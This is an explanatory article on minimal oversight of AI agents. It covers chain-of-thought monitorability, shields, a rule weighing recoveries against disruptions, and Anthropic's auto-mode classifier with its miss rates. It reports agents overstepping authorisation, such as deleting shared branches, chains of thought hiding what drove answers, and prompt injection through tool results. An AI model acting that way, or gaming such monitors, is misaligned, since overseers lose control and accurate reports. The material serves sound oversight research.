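# Correcting autonomous language model agents only when necessary, without constraining their reasoning

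## What an overseer can see and change in an agent's run

A language model takes in text and produces more text. It becomes an agent when software turns some of that output into actions, such as querying a database, editing a file or making a payment, and feeds the results back so the model can choose its next step. Agents now work this way, sometimes for hours, without human instructions between steps. They make mistakes, and some, like sending money to the wrong card, are hard to undo. People who run agents therefore want to catch errors while the work is still under way. They also want to intervene rarely, because supervision takes attention and an agent that needs steering at every step saves little work.

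An overseer, who may be a person or another model, can correct only the parts of an agent's work that they can access. Examining a single run, which is one attempt at a task from the instruction to the end, shows which parts these are.

### One run of a refund agent

Suppose an online retailer hands its refund requests to an agent. (The retailer and all its figures are illustrative.) The agent has four tools, which let it look up an order, search the returns policy, refund a customer's card and send an email. The retailer has told it to settle each request in line with the policy.

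A customer writes that a pair of headphones arrived with a cracked hinge. The model first writes that it needs the order details and then the rule on damaged goods. This text is its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts or answers. It then takes an action by writing a tool call to look up the order. The software runs the lookup and returns an observation, in this case a record showing that the £80 headphones were delivered nine days ago and that a £15 voucher was used at checkout. The model reads the record together with everything that came before, reasons again, and searches the policy, finding that damaged goods qualify for a full refund within 30 days. It then writes another tool call to pay the customer £80.

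The customer paid £65. If the payment goes through, the agent next observes a routine confirmation and sends a friendly email, and the run looks like a success except for the amount. The moment just before the payment is a natural checkpoint, a point where an overseer may step in.

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) gave this loop its now familiar form. At step *t* the agent has a context *c*ₜ, the sequence of observations and actions so far, and it picks its next action *a*ₜ with probability π(*a*ₜ | *c*ₜ), where π is the agent's policy. *ReAct* expanded the set of possible actions from *A* to *A* ∪ *L*, where *L* is the space of language, so writing a thought also counts as an action. An action in *A* goes to the environment and returns an observation, while a thought returns no observation and is only added to the context, which the agent reads at later steps.

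Thoughts still help the agent perform better. In ALFWorld, a text game set in a simulated household, the best prompt with thoughts solved 71% of games and the best prompt without them solved 45%. Yao and colleagues also noticed a drawback to prescribing how the model reasons. On a question-answering test, they made it alternate thoughts and actions at every step. Faulty reasoning caused 47% of the failures in a sample they labelled by hand, against 16% for a model that reasoned freely without tools. The comparison is loose, because the free reasoner failed mostly by inventing facts, and the model behind both figures dates from 2022. But Yao and colleagues blamed the rigid structure, which is an early hint of why one might want to correct an agent without dictating its reasoning.

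*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) separates four things that people often lump together as "the agent": the model, the harness (the software that manages prompts, tools, credentials and approval gates), the environment, and the person or institution that delegates the task. The model proposes a refund, the harness passes it on or holds it, and the environment, here a card network, moves the money. An overseer therefore acts mostly through the harness. A check on format alone would not have helped with the headphones, because the £80 call named a real tool and gave it valid arguments. Zhu and Cai point out that a correctly formatted tool call may still be unauthorised or fail to produce the result the delegator wanted.

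### Reasoning in words and reasoning in activations

*When to Intervene?* (2026) defines the trace of an agent's run as a time-ordered record of actions, observations and, "if available", the agent's reasoning. A product may show an overseer the agent's answers but hide its chain of thought. *Lie to Me* (2026) tested how much this can conceal by planting hints in questions and checking whether models acknowledged them. One open model, GPT-OSS-120B, acknowledged the hints in 93.0% of its chains of thought but in 0.0% of its answers. Two ways of scoring acknowledgments disagreed by about 13 percentage points overall, so the exact figures deserve some caution, but the gap between chains of thought and answers is far larger than that.

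An overseer who reads every word an agent writes still does not see its latent reasoning, which takes place in the model's activations (the arrays of numbers it calculates on the way from one word to the next) and never comes out in words. *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (2025) describes models that carry out many steps of inference entirely in activations. It estimates that a written token (a word or piece of a word) carries about 15 bits, while a hidden state (one array of activations) of 2,560 sixteen-bit numbers holds about 40,960. This 2,700-fold difference is in raw capacity and doesn't show how much more a model thinks than it writes. Ordinary models, which aren't specially designed for latent reasoning, also do some of their reasoning in activations.

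Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that the written part of a model's reasoning is worth reading because of how the Transformer, the design behind nearly all leading models, works. While a Transformer computes a token, information flows only from earlier layers to later ones. To use a late result in an early layer, the model has to write it down and read it again. A long enough chain of dependent steps must therefore pass through the text, which serves as working memory. The refund agent probably has to write something down to reconcile three part-shipments with two vouchers, but it can form the impression that a customer sounds honest without writing anything. Korbak and colleagues accordingly claim only that some of the reasoning on hard tasks appears in the text, and they accept that other relevant reasoning may not.

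One might still hope that when a model cannot reach an answer without writing, the writing will name whatever drove the answer. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, tested this on a difficult medical-diagnosis task, among others. They ran each case with and without some attribute of the patient, and kept the cases where the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the right diagnosis without a chain of thought. If *p*₁ is the rate of correct answers with the attribute present and *p*₀ the rate without it, then at least

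*R* = (*p*₁ − *p*₀) / *p*₁

of the correct answers owe something to the attribute. To carry the arithmetic over to the retailer: if the agent approves 50% of claims that mention a loyalty card and 40% of the same claims with the mention removed, then at least a fifth of the approvals in the loyalty-card group depended on it. In the medical task the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of correct responses and a clinical attribute at least 24%, and the chain of thought almost never mentioned either influence. These were fairly small open models on harmless tasks, and the method shows omissions across many runs, never in a particular one. Bürger and colleagues do not conclude that written reasoning should contain everything. A readable account has to leave things out; the trouble is that it left out factors that mattered.

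Researchers disagree about how much a model decides before it starts writing. This matters to an overseer because, as *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) points out, editing the visible text should be the strongest way to change the outcome if that text carries the reasoning. If hidden states carry it, the model should often commit to a choice before or apart from the text. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, found evidence of early commitment. They trained a simple classifier on the activations of two open models and could predict with high accuracy, before the first word of reasoning, whether the model would call a tool. When they pushed the activations towards or away from a call, the strongest settings reversed between 11% and 79% of choices in reasoning mode, and the chain of thought often justified the reversal. One model,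 asked to play a song when its only tool set the volume, had correctly declined, but after the push it reasoned its way to setting the volume to 100.

Other results suggest the opposite. *A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools* (2026) studied Qwen3-4B, one of the models that Esakkiraja and colleagues used. It found that needless tool calls were barely detectable at the end of the prompt (average precision 0.083, where 1 is perfect) but much easier to detect at the end of the reasoning (0.676). *Why2Speak* (2026) likewise reports a reasoning model whose decision to step in formed late in its chain of thought. It is also unclear whether probes detect decisions. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) probed a model just before it wrote a wrong candidate answer. The probes recovered that candidate 96.6% of the time and the model's eventual answer 22.1%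 of the time, close to chance. A successful readout may therefore reflect the next word more than a settled choice, although the pattern reversed with another model, task and probe. The timing of decisions probably varies with the model and the kind of decision, so it would be rash to assume that the chain of thought either fully records a decision or merely justifies one already made.

### Observing and changing

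Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, define human oversight as the mechanisms through which people monitor, validate, intervene in or override what an automated system does. An overseer can therefore observe (by monitoring and validating) or change (by intervening and overriding) either an agent's actions or its written reasoning.

| | Actions | Reasoning |
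|---|---|---|
| **Observe** | A supervisor compares the pending £80 refund with the £65 on the receipt. | A supervisor reads the chain of thought and sees that it takes the list price for the price paid. |
| **Change** | A supervisor replaces the £80 refund with one of £65. | A supervisor rewrites the sentence about the price, and the agent carries on from the new version. |

The left-hand column is action-level oversight, and the right-hand column is thought-level oversight. *ReplayRCA* (2026) describes an unusually pure form of action-level oversight. A supervising model watches an agent in a simulated back office and receives a query before every irreversible step. Once per run, it may replace the pending action with one action of its own. The supervisor cannot talk to the agent, and the harness discards or shortens the free-text fields in the replacement to prevent the supervisor from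 using them to give advice.

Yao and colleagues also give an early example of changing the reasoning. An agent in the household game was failing because it had written down something false. A person deleted the false sentence and added some hints to a later thought, and the agent then succeeded. Making the same correction through actions would have meant typing tens of commands. This was one demonstration, and Yao and colleagues left systematic study for later.

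A change in one column can affect the other. If a supervisor changes the refund to £65, the agent next reads a confirmation for £65 and reasons from that. *AgentTether* (2026) uses this effect deliberately. Its harness appends corrections to tool results before the model reads them, which steers the model's next thought without editing any of its thoughts. A workable boundary is whether the agent writes every sentence of its own chain of thought. If it does, the overseer has changed what the agent reasons about but not the reasoning itself, though a very prescriptive message would blur that distinction.

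All four possibilities concern a single run. A correction changes the context but not the model's parameters, the numbers set in training, so the refund agent may misread a voucher the same way tomorrow. Training changes the parameters and therefore every later run. *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) notes that some developers reuse human corrections as training data. This matters most for reasoning. Korbak and colleagues warn that training a model to produce approved reasoning may make the text a less faithful guide to how it decides. A supervisor who reads the refund agent's reasoning and blocks a payment does not have this effect, provided the episode stays out of the training data.

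### Three scales of minimal intervention

Correcting an agent only when necessary means limiting at least three things: how often the overseer steps in, how much each correction changes, and any interference with the agent's reasoning.

A messier request might involve three parcels, two vouchers and a partial refund already paid. One supervisor stops the agent, works out the amount by hand, pays it and closes the request. Another lets the agent carry on and sends it ten short prompts, such as a reminder to check the second voucher. The takeover is a single intervention that rewrites none of the agent's thoughts, but it replaces all the agent's remaining work and so ends its reasoning. Each prompt changes very little, but all ten enter the context from which the agent reasons. A supervisor who changes six words in one thought scores well on frequency and size but badly on the remaining scale,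 because the change directly edits the agent's reasoning.

Designers trade these off differently. The supervisor in *ReplayRCA* is restrained on all three scales, so it cannot explain a mistaken assumption to the agent, which may then repeat it. Because *AgentTether* allows many small corrections, it has to limit them by enforcing gaps between interventions, suppressing repeated reminders and stopping once the agent has taken the expected corrective actions.

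The agent also partly determines how often an overseer has to step in. In *Human Interventions as Labels*, an agent is told to ship the draft addressed to Sam, finds exactly one such draft, and still asks which one the user means. The models in that study asked a needless question on 82–93% of unambiguous requests. Each question takes a person little effort to answer, and the final action is usually right, but frequent routine requests lead to approval fatigue, in which people stop looking closely at what they approve.

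### The shield, and the rule it needs

Reinforcement learning, an older field in which a program learns by trial and error to collect reward, gave "only when necessary" an exact meaning. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) proposed a component called a shield. A shield can sit in front of the learner and offer it only safe actions, or sit behind it and replace a chosen action if, and only if, that action is unsafe. The second arrangement works on an already trained agent and requires no knowledge of its inner workings. It does very well on the three scales because it never alters the reasoning, replaces one action at a time, and intervenes only where its safety guarantee requires it.

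Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate the idea with a hot water tank that holds 100 litres and must never overflow or run dry. An open valve lets in between one and two litres a second, outflow ranges from zero to one litre a second, and the valve must stay in each position for at least three seconds. The shield forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres. If the valve opened at 94 litres, it could not close for three seconds, and in that time maximum inflow with no outflow would fill the tank to the brim.

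The shield works out in advance when it must intervene, using a formal rule and a coarse model of how the environment can respond. It treats the situation as a game against the environment and permits only actions after which it can still avoid a violation, whatever happens next. "Necessary" therefore means necessary in the worst case, so the shield often intervenes when somebody would have run a tap and the tank would have been fine anyway. *Follow the STARs* (2025) states the principle more strictly, with a shield that intervenes if and only if the system will surely break the rule. Both versions need a rule and a way to look ahead.

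A shield can enforce some of the refund agent's rules. A programmer can write "Never refund more than the customer paid" as a rule for the harness to check, and it would have stopped the £80 payment. "Refund only genuine damage" is harder to enforce, because no field in the order record shows whether the hinge cracked in the post or someone stepped on it. The water-tank game has 602 states and a valve that opens or closes, whereas an agent with an email tool can send any message, and no simple model predicts how a customer will respond to a refusal. Mitchell and colleagues observe that nobody can list all of an agent's possible action sequences and failures, because developers build agents precisely to handle tasks without step-by-step instructions. A retailer can use a shield to limit the amount of a refund, but whether to pay at all remains a judgement, and an overseer can wrongly approve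 or refuse it.

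## When a correction helps and when it does harm

A supervisor who checks the refund agent's payments will stop some wrong ones, but will sometimes block a correct payment or send a warning that makes the agent drop a sound decision. Whether the corrections help overall depends on how often they prevent a mistake, how often they cause one, and how often the agent would have failed unsupervised. *The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, 2026) combines these three rates into a simple rule.

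### Recoveries against disruptions

Suppose an agent attempts *N* tasks alone and then attempts the same tasks with an overseer. Each task falls into one of four cells.

| | Fails with the overseer | Succeeds with the overseer |
|---|---|---|
| **Fails alone** | *A* | *C* (recoveries) |
| **Succeeds alone** | *B* (disruptions) | *D* |

The failure rate without oversight is *p* = (*A* + *C*) / *N*. The recovery rate is *r* = *C* / (*A* + *C*), the share of failing runs that the overseer rescues. The disruption rate is *d* = *B* / (*B* + *D*), the share of good runs that the overseer spoils. Adding the overseer moves the number of successes from *B* + *D* to *C* + *D*, so the success rate changes by (*C* − *B*) / *N*. Written with the three rates, this is

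change in success = *p*·*r* − (1 − *p*)·*d*.

The change is positive only when

*p* > *d* / (*r* + *d*).

Suppose, for illustration, that the refund agent wrongly settles 100 of every 1,000 requests. An overseer corrects half of those (*r* = 0.5) but causes a tenth of the other 900 to fail (*d* = 0.1). That makes 50 recoveries and 90 disruptions, so the retailer has 40 more wrong settlements than it would without the overseer. The overseer is five times as likely to correct a failing run as to disrupt a good one, but good runs outnumber failing ones nine to one. At these rates, intervention reduces wrong settlements only if the agent alone would fail on more than about 17% of requests.

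A high failure rate isn't enough to make intervention helpful, because if the overseer never rescues a failing run, the threshold rises to 100%. Vasudev and colleagues tested a setting close to this, in which a model wrote each software fix in a single attempt, with no later steps in which to recover. The model failed 90% of the tasks, and intervening left its success rate either unchanged or 2.2 percentage points lower, a difference well within the noise.

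### An accurate critic that lowered success

For their main experiments, Vasudev and colleagues trained a critic, a small model (0.6 billion parameters) that reads a run in progress and estimates the chance that it will fail. They trained it on 7,636 steps from earlier runs, each labelled with its run's final outcome. On tasks outside the training set, the critic reached an AUROC of 0.94, which means that given one random example from a failing run and one from a successful run, it rates the failing one as riskier 94% of the time.

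When the critic's estimated chance of failure exceeded 60%, the software intervened in one of two ways. Rollback undid the agent's last action and let the agent try again. Append left the action in place and added a fixed warning that the critic predicted failure and that the agent should reconsider. Vasudev and colleagues tried both methods with the critic's raw scores and with calibrated scores, rescaled to match real failure rates more closely. Each of the four variants could intervene at most three times per run.

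They tested three agents on HotPotQA (questions that require combining facts from several sources), GAIA (assistant tasks that involve web searches and other tools) and ALFWorld, the household game from the *ReAct* experiments. The table gives each agent's percentage success rate when working alone, then the range across the four variants.

| Agent | HotPotQA | GAIA | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
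| Qwen-3-8B | 57.0 → 49.7–54.7 | 18.9 → 8.9–14.5 | 5.8 → 6.9–8.6 |
| GLM-4.7 | 70.3 → 66.7–70.3 | 34.4 → 23.3–31.1 | 14.7 → 13.4–15.8 |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0 → 34.7–38.5 | 46.7 → 12.2–16.7 | 16.1 → 15.3–16.6 |

No variant beat the unassisted agent on HotPotQA or GAIA. GLM-4.7 was at best unchanged on HotPotQA, while MiniMax-M2.1 fell from 64% to about 38% even with the gentlest variants. Only on ALFWorld, where the agents fail at least 84% of the time, did the critic help, and the largest gain was 2.8 points. Vasudev and colleagues treat that gain as directional evidence, since their test could reliably detect only differences of about 4 points. (They also write that no intervention lowered success on ALFWorld, but their own results include several small drops.)

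The harm on HotPotQA came almost entirely from interrupting agents that were already right. Every run the critic spoiled was one the agent alone would have finished correctly within its first two steps. For example, when asked which star of *Roseanne* appears in *Scream 2*, Qwen-3-8B immediately had the right answer, Laurie Metcalf. The critic intervened, the agent searched, the search triggered another intervention, and the agent ran out of steps without answering. MiniMax-M2.1 was especially prone to this. It left 3.3% of the questions unanswered on its own and 46.1% with the critic.

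Vasudev and colleagues therefore advise against intervening in the first two steps. In their tests, waiting recovered 2 to 3 points. This advice may not suit every task, because an agent that nearly always fails has few early successes for an intervention to disrupt. On ALFWorld, delaying interventions until late in the run eliminated their benefit. Qwen-3-8B succeeded 4.3% of the time with late rollbacks and 5.8% with late warnings, compared with 5.8% without intervention.

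Vasudev and colleagues also tested how much the critic's timing mattered by triggering rollbacks at random, at the critic's own rate. On HotPotQA, random rollbacks lowered Qwen-3-8B's score to 49.0%, and the critic's rollbacks lowered it to 51.0%. They conclude that most of the harm comes from intervening at all, not from bad timing. The comparison is less reliable than it looks, because the same critic with the same settings averaged 54.7% in the main results, which would make its advantage over random rollbacks nearly 6 points instead of 2. Both of the critic's scores are below the 57.0% that the agent reached alone.

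It is less clear why MiniMax-M2.1's performance fell so much more than GLM-4.7's. Vasudev and colleagues partly attribute the difference to calibration, which cut interventions per task from 2.50 to 0.73 for GLM-4.7 but only from 2.78 to 2.71 for MiniMax-M2.1. Calibration can't be the whole explanation, because GLM-4.7 also stayed at 70.3% under rollback with the uncalibrated critic, which interrupted both agents about equally often. The two agents seem to respond differently to corrections.

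### Perfect prediction, or a second attempt

A perfect critic would intervene only in runs that were going to fail, so it would cause no disruptions and the gain would be *p*·*r*. Vasudev and colleagues estimate this ceiling for calibrated rollback on HotPotQA at 7.7 points for Qwen-3-8B, 4.7 for GLM-4.7 and 4.0 for MiniMax-M2.1. The ceiling is low because rollback would rescue only about 18%, 16% and 11% of the failing runs (each gain divided by the agent's failure rate), and more accurate prediction can't raise those percentages.

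An alternative is to let the agent do the task twice without intervening and keep the better result. With a perfect judge, this best-of-two selection would add 11.0 points for Qwen-3-8B, 6.7 for GLM-4.7 and 11.0 for MiniMax-M2.1. (*The Intervention Paradox* gives a range of 11 to 17 points in its text, but its table of results supports only these lower figures.) Selection can't derail a run because it happens only after both runs have finished.

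Running the agent twice and keeping the better run roughly doubles the cost, and it requires a way to choose between the runs. When Vasudev and colleagues had their critic choose between one successful and one failed run, it chose correctly in 7 of 11 cases for GLM-4.7 and 2 of 8 for Qwen-3-8B. These samples are too small to be conclusive, but they give no reason to think that the critic can come close to always choosing the better run.

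Selection also works only when the agent can safely do the work twice. The refund agent cannot pay a customer two different amounts and then keep the better payment, but it could prepare two settlements and have a supervisor choose between them before it pays. A disagreement between the two settlements would also be a useful warning.

### What a pilot can forecast

Since *r* and *d* vary so much between agents, Vasudev and colleagues recommend measuring them in a pilot of 50 to 100 tasks before deploying any intervention. Their own pilot ran Qwen-3-8B on 50 ALFWorld tasks and found *p* = 0.89, *r* = 0.12 and *d* = 0.56. The threshold is then

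0.56 / (0.12 + 0.56) ≈ 0.82.

The agent's failure rate is higher than this, so the rule favours intervening. The expected gain is 0.89 × 0.12 − 0.11 × 0.56 ≈ 0.045, or about 4.5 points.

*The Intervention Paradox* mistakenly treats "more recoveries than disruptions" as equivalent to *d*/*r* being below 1. Recoveries outnumber disruptions whenever *d*/*r* is below *p*/(1 − *p*), which was about 8 in the pilot. There *d*/*r* was about 4.7, and recoveries outnumbered disruptions because 12% of the many failures was more than 56% of the few successes. Vasudev and colleagues advise switching from intervention to selection whenever *d*/*r* exceeds 1, which would have meant turning the critic off in the one setting where it seemed to help.

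The 4.5 points come from applying the formula to the same tasks that supplied its rates, so they restate the gain already observed on those tasks (4.7 points for rollback, before rounding). They would be a forecast only if the rates carried over to new tasks. On the full set of 202 ALFWorld tasks, correction still helped, but by less than the pilot rates implied. The agent failed 94% of the time there, which together with the pilot's *r* and *d* implies a gain of about 8 points. The best variant gained 2.8 points, and rollback gained 2.1.

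The small sample probably explains much of the gap. The published percentages are consistent with 150 runs, three for each task, of which the agent alone completed 16. If so, the disruption rate of 56% comes from 9 runs out of 16, and its 95% interval runs from about 33% to 77%. Even with the recovery rate held at 12%, the threshold could then lie between 73% and 87%, and the top of that range is close to the failure rate of 89%. The refund agent would instead have too few failures. If it fails 10% of the time, a pilot of 50 requests will contain about five from which to estimate *r*.

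Luck also distorts the rates. An agent may fail a task on one attempt and succeed on the next without help, and a comparison of separate runs will count that as a recovery. On average, luck turns as many successes into failures as failures into successes, so it cancels out of the net change, but it inflates both *r* and *d*. If an intervention had no effect and every difference were luck, *d* / (*r* + *d*) would equal *p*, and the rule would be useless.

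One remedy is to continue a single run from the same state twice, once with the correction and once without. In *When Harnesses Lose the Signal*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this with an agent playing ALFWorld, after showing it an outdated or blank observation. In the corrected branch, the software read the environment's current state and gave the agent a fresh observation. The model's settings made its output deterministic, so any difference in outcome came from this refresh.

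Xiao and colleagues used these paired outcomes to train a policy for deciding when to refresh. It estimates the chance that the agent has received a bad observation and, separately, the chances of success with and without a refresh. Separate estimates matter because detecting an error is a different task from predicting whether a particular remedy will work. In 300 test episodes, the policy raised the success rate of Qwen3-14B from 70.33% to 73.33%, or nine more successes, and it never interrupted an episode in which the observations had been correct. The gain is small, and the researchers had planted the errors, but the policy helped an agent that already succeeded most of the time, the kind of agent that the critic on HotPotQA harmed.

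### Corrections with more information

A refresh gives the agent a fact about its environment. The warning in *The Intervention Paradox* said only that the agent was probably wrong, which would lead many people to abandon a correct answer. A more specific correction might fix more failing runs and disrupt fewer that would have succeeded.

*Steer, Don't Solve* (Gandhi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) offers the best evidence that corrections can help. Gandhi and colleagues trained small critics to identify what a coding agent was doing wrong and suggest a better direction in a sentence or two, without writing any code. The critic commented every five or ten steps. In one run, the agent's editing command kept inserting duplicate copies of a method. The critic pointed out the repetition and suggested rewriting the passage another way, and the agent then solved the task. On SWE-bench Verified, a set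 of 500 real software issues, the trained critics improved six coding agents by between 5.6 and 16.0 points. The paper reports the better of the two commenting frequencies for each agent, which slightly inflates the results.

These gains are consistent with the rule. Unaided, all six agents failed between 78% and 97% of the tasks, so most runs were failures that a correction might rescue, not successes it might disrupt. Gandhi and colleagues report only the net change, which leaves *r* and *d* unknown. But because disruptions can only reduce a gain, the recovery rate must be at least the gain divided by the failure rate. For GLM-4.7-Flash, which gained 16.0 points, the recovery rate was at least 20%.

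The quality of the advice made a large difference. An untrained critic with 4 billion parameters lowered the success of one agent, GPT-OSS-120B, from 20.4% to 16.8%. After training, a critic of the same size raised it to 34.8%. Saying more does not seem to be enough. When Vasudev and colleagues replaced their fixed warning with feedback generated by the agent's own model, Qwen-3-8B improved from 49.7% to 54.0% on HotPotQA, still short of the 57.0% it reached alone, but MiniMax-M2.1 dropped further, from 36.7% to 24.7%.

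Software did the correcting in all of these experiments, and a human supervisor might do better. Someone at the retailer could tell the agent that the customer had used a £15 voucher, which is both specific and true. But agents don't always make good use of what people tell them. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) compared matched runs of web agents with and without scripted messages in which a user added to, revised or withdrew part of a request. The messages generally improved success, but unevenly, and even capable agents often carried on with outdated assumptions. (These messages changed the goal, which may be harder to absorb than a correction of a plain mistake.)

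Another reason for caution is that Vasudev and colleagues tested one 8-billion-parameter model and two larger ones, none of which is among the strongest today. A stronger agent fails less often, so there are fewer failures to rescue. It may also respond better to corrections, which would raise *r* and lower *d*. The published rates are not enough to tell which effect would be larger, so a retailer that changes its agent's model would have to run the pilot again.

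### When some failures cost more than others

The rule counts every failure equally, whether the refund agent has sent a clumsy email or paid £800 to the wrong card. An overseer who slightly lowers the overall success rate may still be worth having if they prevent the expensive failures.

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes a similar problem in LookOut, a program that read a user's email and offered to schedule meetings. LookOut had to decide whether to step in without knowing if the user wanted help. Horvitz assigned a value to each of the four possible outcomes (acting or not acting, when the user does or doesn't want help). He then calculated how likely the user must be to want help for acting and waiting to have the same expected value. The program should act when the probability is above that threshold. The threshold rises, for example, when the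 user is deep in other work, because an unwanted interruption is then more disruptive.

The same reasoning extends the rule of Vasudev and colleagues, who do not weight outcomes by cost. Let *q* be the chance that this particular run is failing. Let *L* be the loss averted by rescuing it, *V* the value of a good run that an intervention might spoil, and *c* the cost of stepping in, such as a reviewer's time. The overseer pays *c* whether or not the run needed help. Here *r* and *d* are the chances that an intervention, once made, rescues a failing run or spoils a good one. Intervening is worthwhile when

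*q*·*r*·*L* > (1 − *q*)·*d*·*V* + *c*,

which is the same as

*q* > (*d*·*V* + *c*) / (*r*·*L* + *d*·*V*).

If stepping in costs nothing and *L* equals *V*, the threshold goes back to *d* / (*r* + *d*).

The overseer from the earlier illustration has *r* = 0.5 and *d* = 0.1. With *V* = 1 and *c* = 0.02, the overseer should step in when a run has more than a 20% chance of failing, if the loss from a failure equals the value of a good run (*L* = 1). If the loss is 20 times as large, the threshold drops to about 1.2%. At that larger loss, the overseer does more good than harm, despite leaving the retailer with 40 extra wrong settlements per 1,000 requests. Rescuing 50 failures would save 1,000 units, while 90 units would be lost to spoilt runs and 20 to the time spent.

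The overhead of intervening, *c*, matters most when errors do little harm. Raising *c* tenfold, to 0.2, lifts the threshold from 20% to 50% when *L* is 1, but only from about 1.2% to 3% when *L* is 20. Xiao and colleagues also weight outcomes, but their weight is a penalty on spoiling a good run, so increasing it makes their policy intervene less, whereas increasing *L* lowers the threshold for intervening.

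The extended rule requires an estimate of *q*, and seeing the agent make a mistake does not put *q* near 1. In *When to Intervene?*, agents repaired 725 of the 1,403 errors in the dataset by themselves. Runs in which the agent repaired all its errors succeeded 60.0% of the time, compared with 20.6% of runs in which it repaired none. The study included no interventions, so it helps estimate *q* but cannot show how often a correction would have helped.

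A critic's estimates are also too imprecise for the lowest thresholds. Even after calibration, the probabilities in *The Intervention Paradox* were off by 13 to 15 percentage points on average, and a critic with errors that large can't distinguish a 1% chance of failure from a 5% chance. It therefore makes more sense for the retailer to check every large payment before it is made than to wait for a critic to flag a problem. This works only if the check requires few resources and rarely spoils a correct payment.

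Horvitz designed LookOut to ask the user as an option between acting and waiting. Asking is usually less useful than doing the right thing straight away, but it does less harm than acting on a wrong guess. It therefore suits the middle range of probabilities, while waiting suits lower ones and acting suits higher ones. The refund agent's overseer could likewise let a routine payment through, hold a doubtful one until a supervisor has compared it with the receipt, and block one that exceeds what the customer paid.

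## Checking actions without reading the reasoning

The retailer needs a way to tell routine payments, which can go through, from doubtful ones, which should be held. An agent may take hundreds of actions in an afternoon, so software has to do most of the sorting. The best-documented system of this kind in everyday use is auto mode, a setting in Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. Claude Code edits files and runs shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) on a programmer's own computer. In auto mode, a second model, called the classifier, reviews the riskier actions before they run, without reading the agent's reasoning.

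Claude Code used to ask for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users approved nearly every request and developed approval fatigue. They could avoid the prompts by confining the agent to a sandbox, which takes work to set up and maintain, or by switching off the checks altogether. Anthropic launched auto mode in March 2026 as a compromise between these options, offering it first to Team customers as a research preview (*Auto mode for Claude Code*). On 14 August it became the default on several paid plans (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). From version 2.1.283, interactive sessions start in auto mode on every plan, and the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) gives the same default after a check in November. Scripted runs still start in manual mode.

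### How auto mode sorts actions

The March design has three tiers. In the first, tools that cannot change anything, such as file reading and text search, run without a check, as do actions that match a narrow rule the user has written. Auto mode suspends rules so broad that they would let the agent run any code. In the second, edits to files inside the project folder also run without a check, because programmers keep earlier versions of those files and can review and undo the changes. In the third, the classifier checks everything else, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project folder. The current documentation lists some exceptions to the second tier. For example, the classifier checks edits to the agent's own configuration even when the file is inside the project.

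The classifier works in two stages. In the first, the model is instructed to err on the side of blocking and outputs a single token, block or allow. Most actions pass and run immediately. If the first stage blocks an action, the model reassesses it using the same text, but reasons in writing before deciding. The second stage takes fairly little extra compute because it runs rarely and can reuse most of the processing from the first.

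Both stages use a prompt that lists more than twenty kinds of action to block, such as destroying data, sending it outside the organisation or skipping a safety check. The prompt also lists exceptions and explains how to tell what the user has authorised. Anything the agent chose on its own counts as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a codebase). The agent listed the branches on the shared server and issued a command to delete those that matched a pattern. Auto mode would block this because the deletion is irreversible and the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

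Anthropic tuned the classifier for this sort of overeager behaviour and for honest mistakes about how much an action affects. An agent that deletes too much while trying to help shows no bad intent, so the classifier has to judge the deletion itself.

### What the classifier reads

The classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The harness first removes the agent's prose and the tool results from the transcript.

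Anthropic removes the agent's prose so that it cannot persuade the classifier to make a bad decision. For example, an agent about to delete a shared file may have written that the user implicitly approved this earlier, and that belief may be the mistake the classifier is meant to catch. Anthropic also removes tool results, because a web page or file can contain instructions that someone planted to hijack the agent (prompt injection), and removing them prevents them from misleading the classifier directly. The agent still reads those results, so a separate program scans them first and adds a warning if something looks suspicious.

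Anthropic also tried putting the prose and tool results back. The classifier then did worse on a test set of overeager actions, possibly because a longer transcript is harder to read and gives the agent's framing more chance to influence the verdict. When Anthropic showed the classifier only the tool calls, without the user's messages, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked actions that users had clearly requested. Anthropic gives no figures for these comparisons.

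The drawback is that the classifier often cannot determine where a detail came from. If the agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that job, the classifier cannot distinguish a name the agent looked up from one it made up.

This loss would matter more for the refund agent than for Claude Code. A classifier with the same design would see the retailer's instruction to settle claims under the policy, followed by a call to refund £80. It would not see the reasoning in which the agent mistook the list price for the price paid, or the order record with the £15 voucher, because that record is a tool result. The payment would therefore look authorised even though it was wrong. Auto mode mainly tests whether the user would have allowed an action, not whether the agent has its facts right.

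The harness can make up part of this loss by passing on a few facts. Claude Code now runs a status check for unsaved work before a command that would discard it, and shows the classifier whether there is any. The classifier also reads CLAUDE.md, a file where developers write standing instructions for the agent. The retailer's harness could likewise fetch the amount paid from the order database and show it to the classifier with the pending refund, without passing on anything the customer wrote.

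Relying on the user's messages causes another problem when one agent delegates part of a job to a second agent. The first agent's instruction looks like a user message to the second agent, so whatever it requests appears authorised. Auto mode therefore checks the delegated task before the handover, while it can still compare the task with the user's request. It also reviews the second agent's actions when that agent returns its work.

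### How often the classifier errs

Anthropic measured false alarms on 10,000 real tool calls by its own staff. It measured misses on 52 dangerous actions that agents had attempted in real sessions, and on 1,000 artificial attempts to send data outside the organisation.

| | False alarms, real use | Misses, real overeager actions | Misses, artificial data leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
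| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

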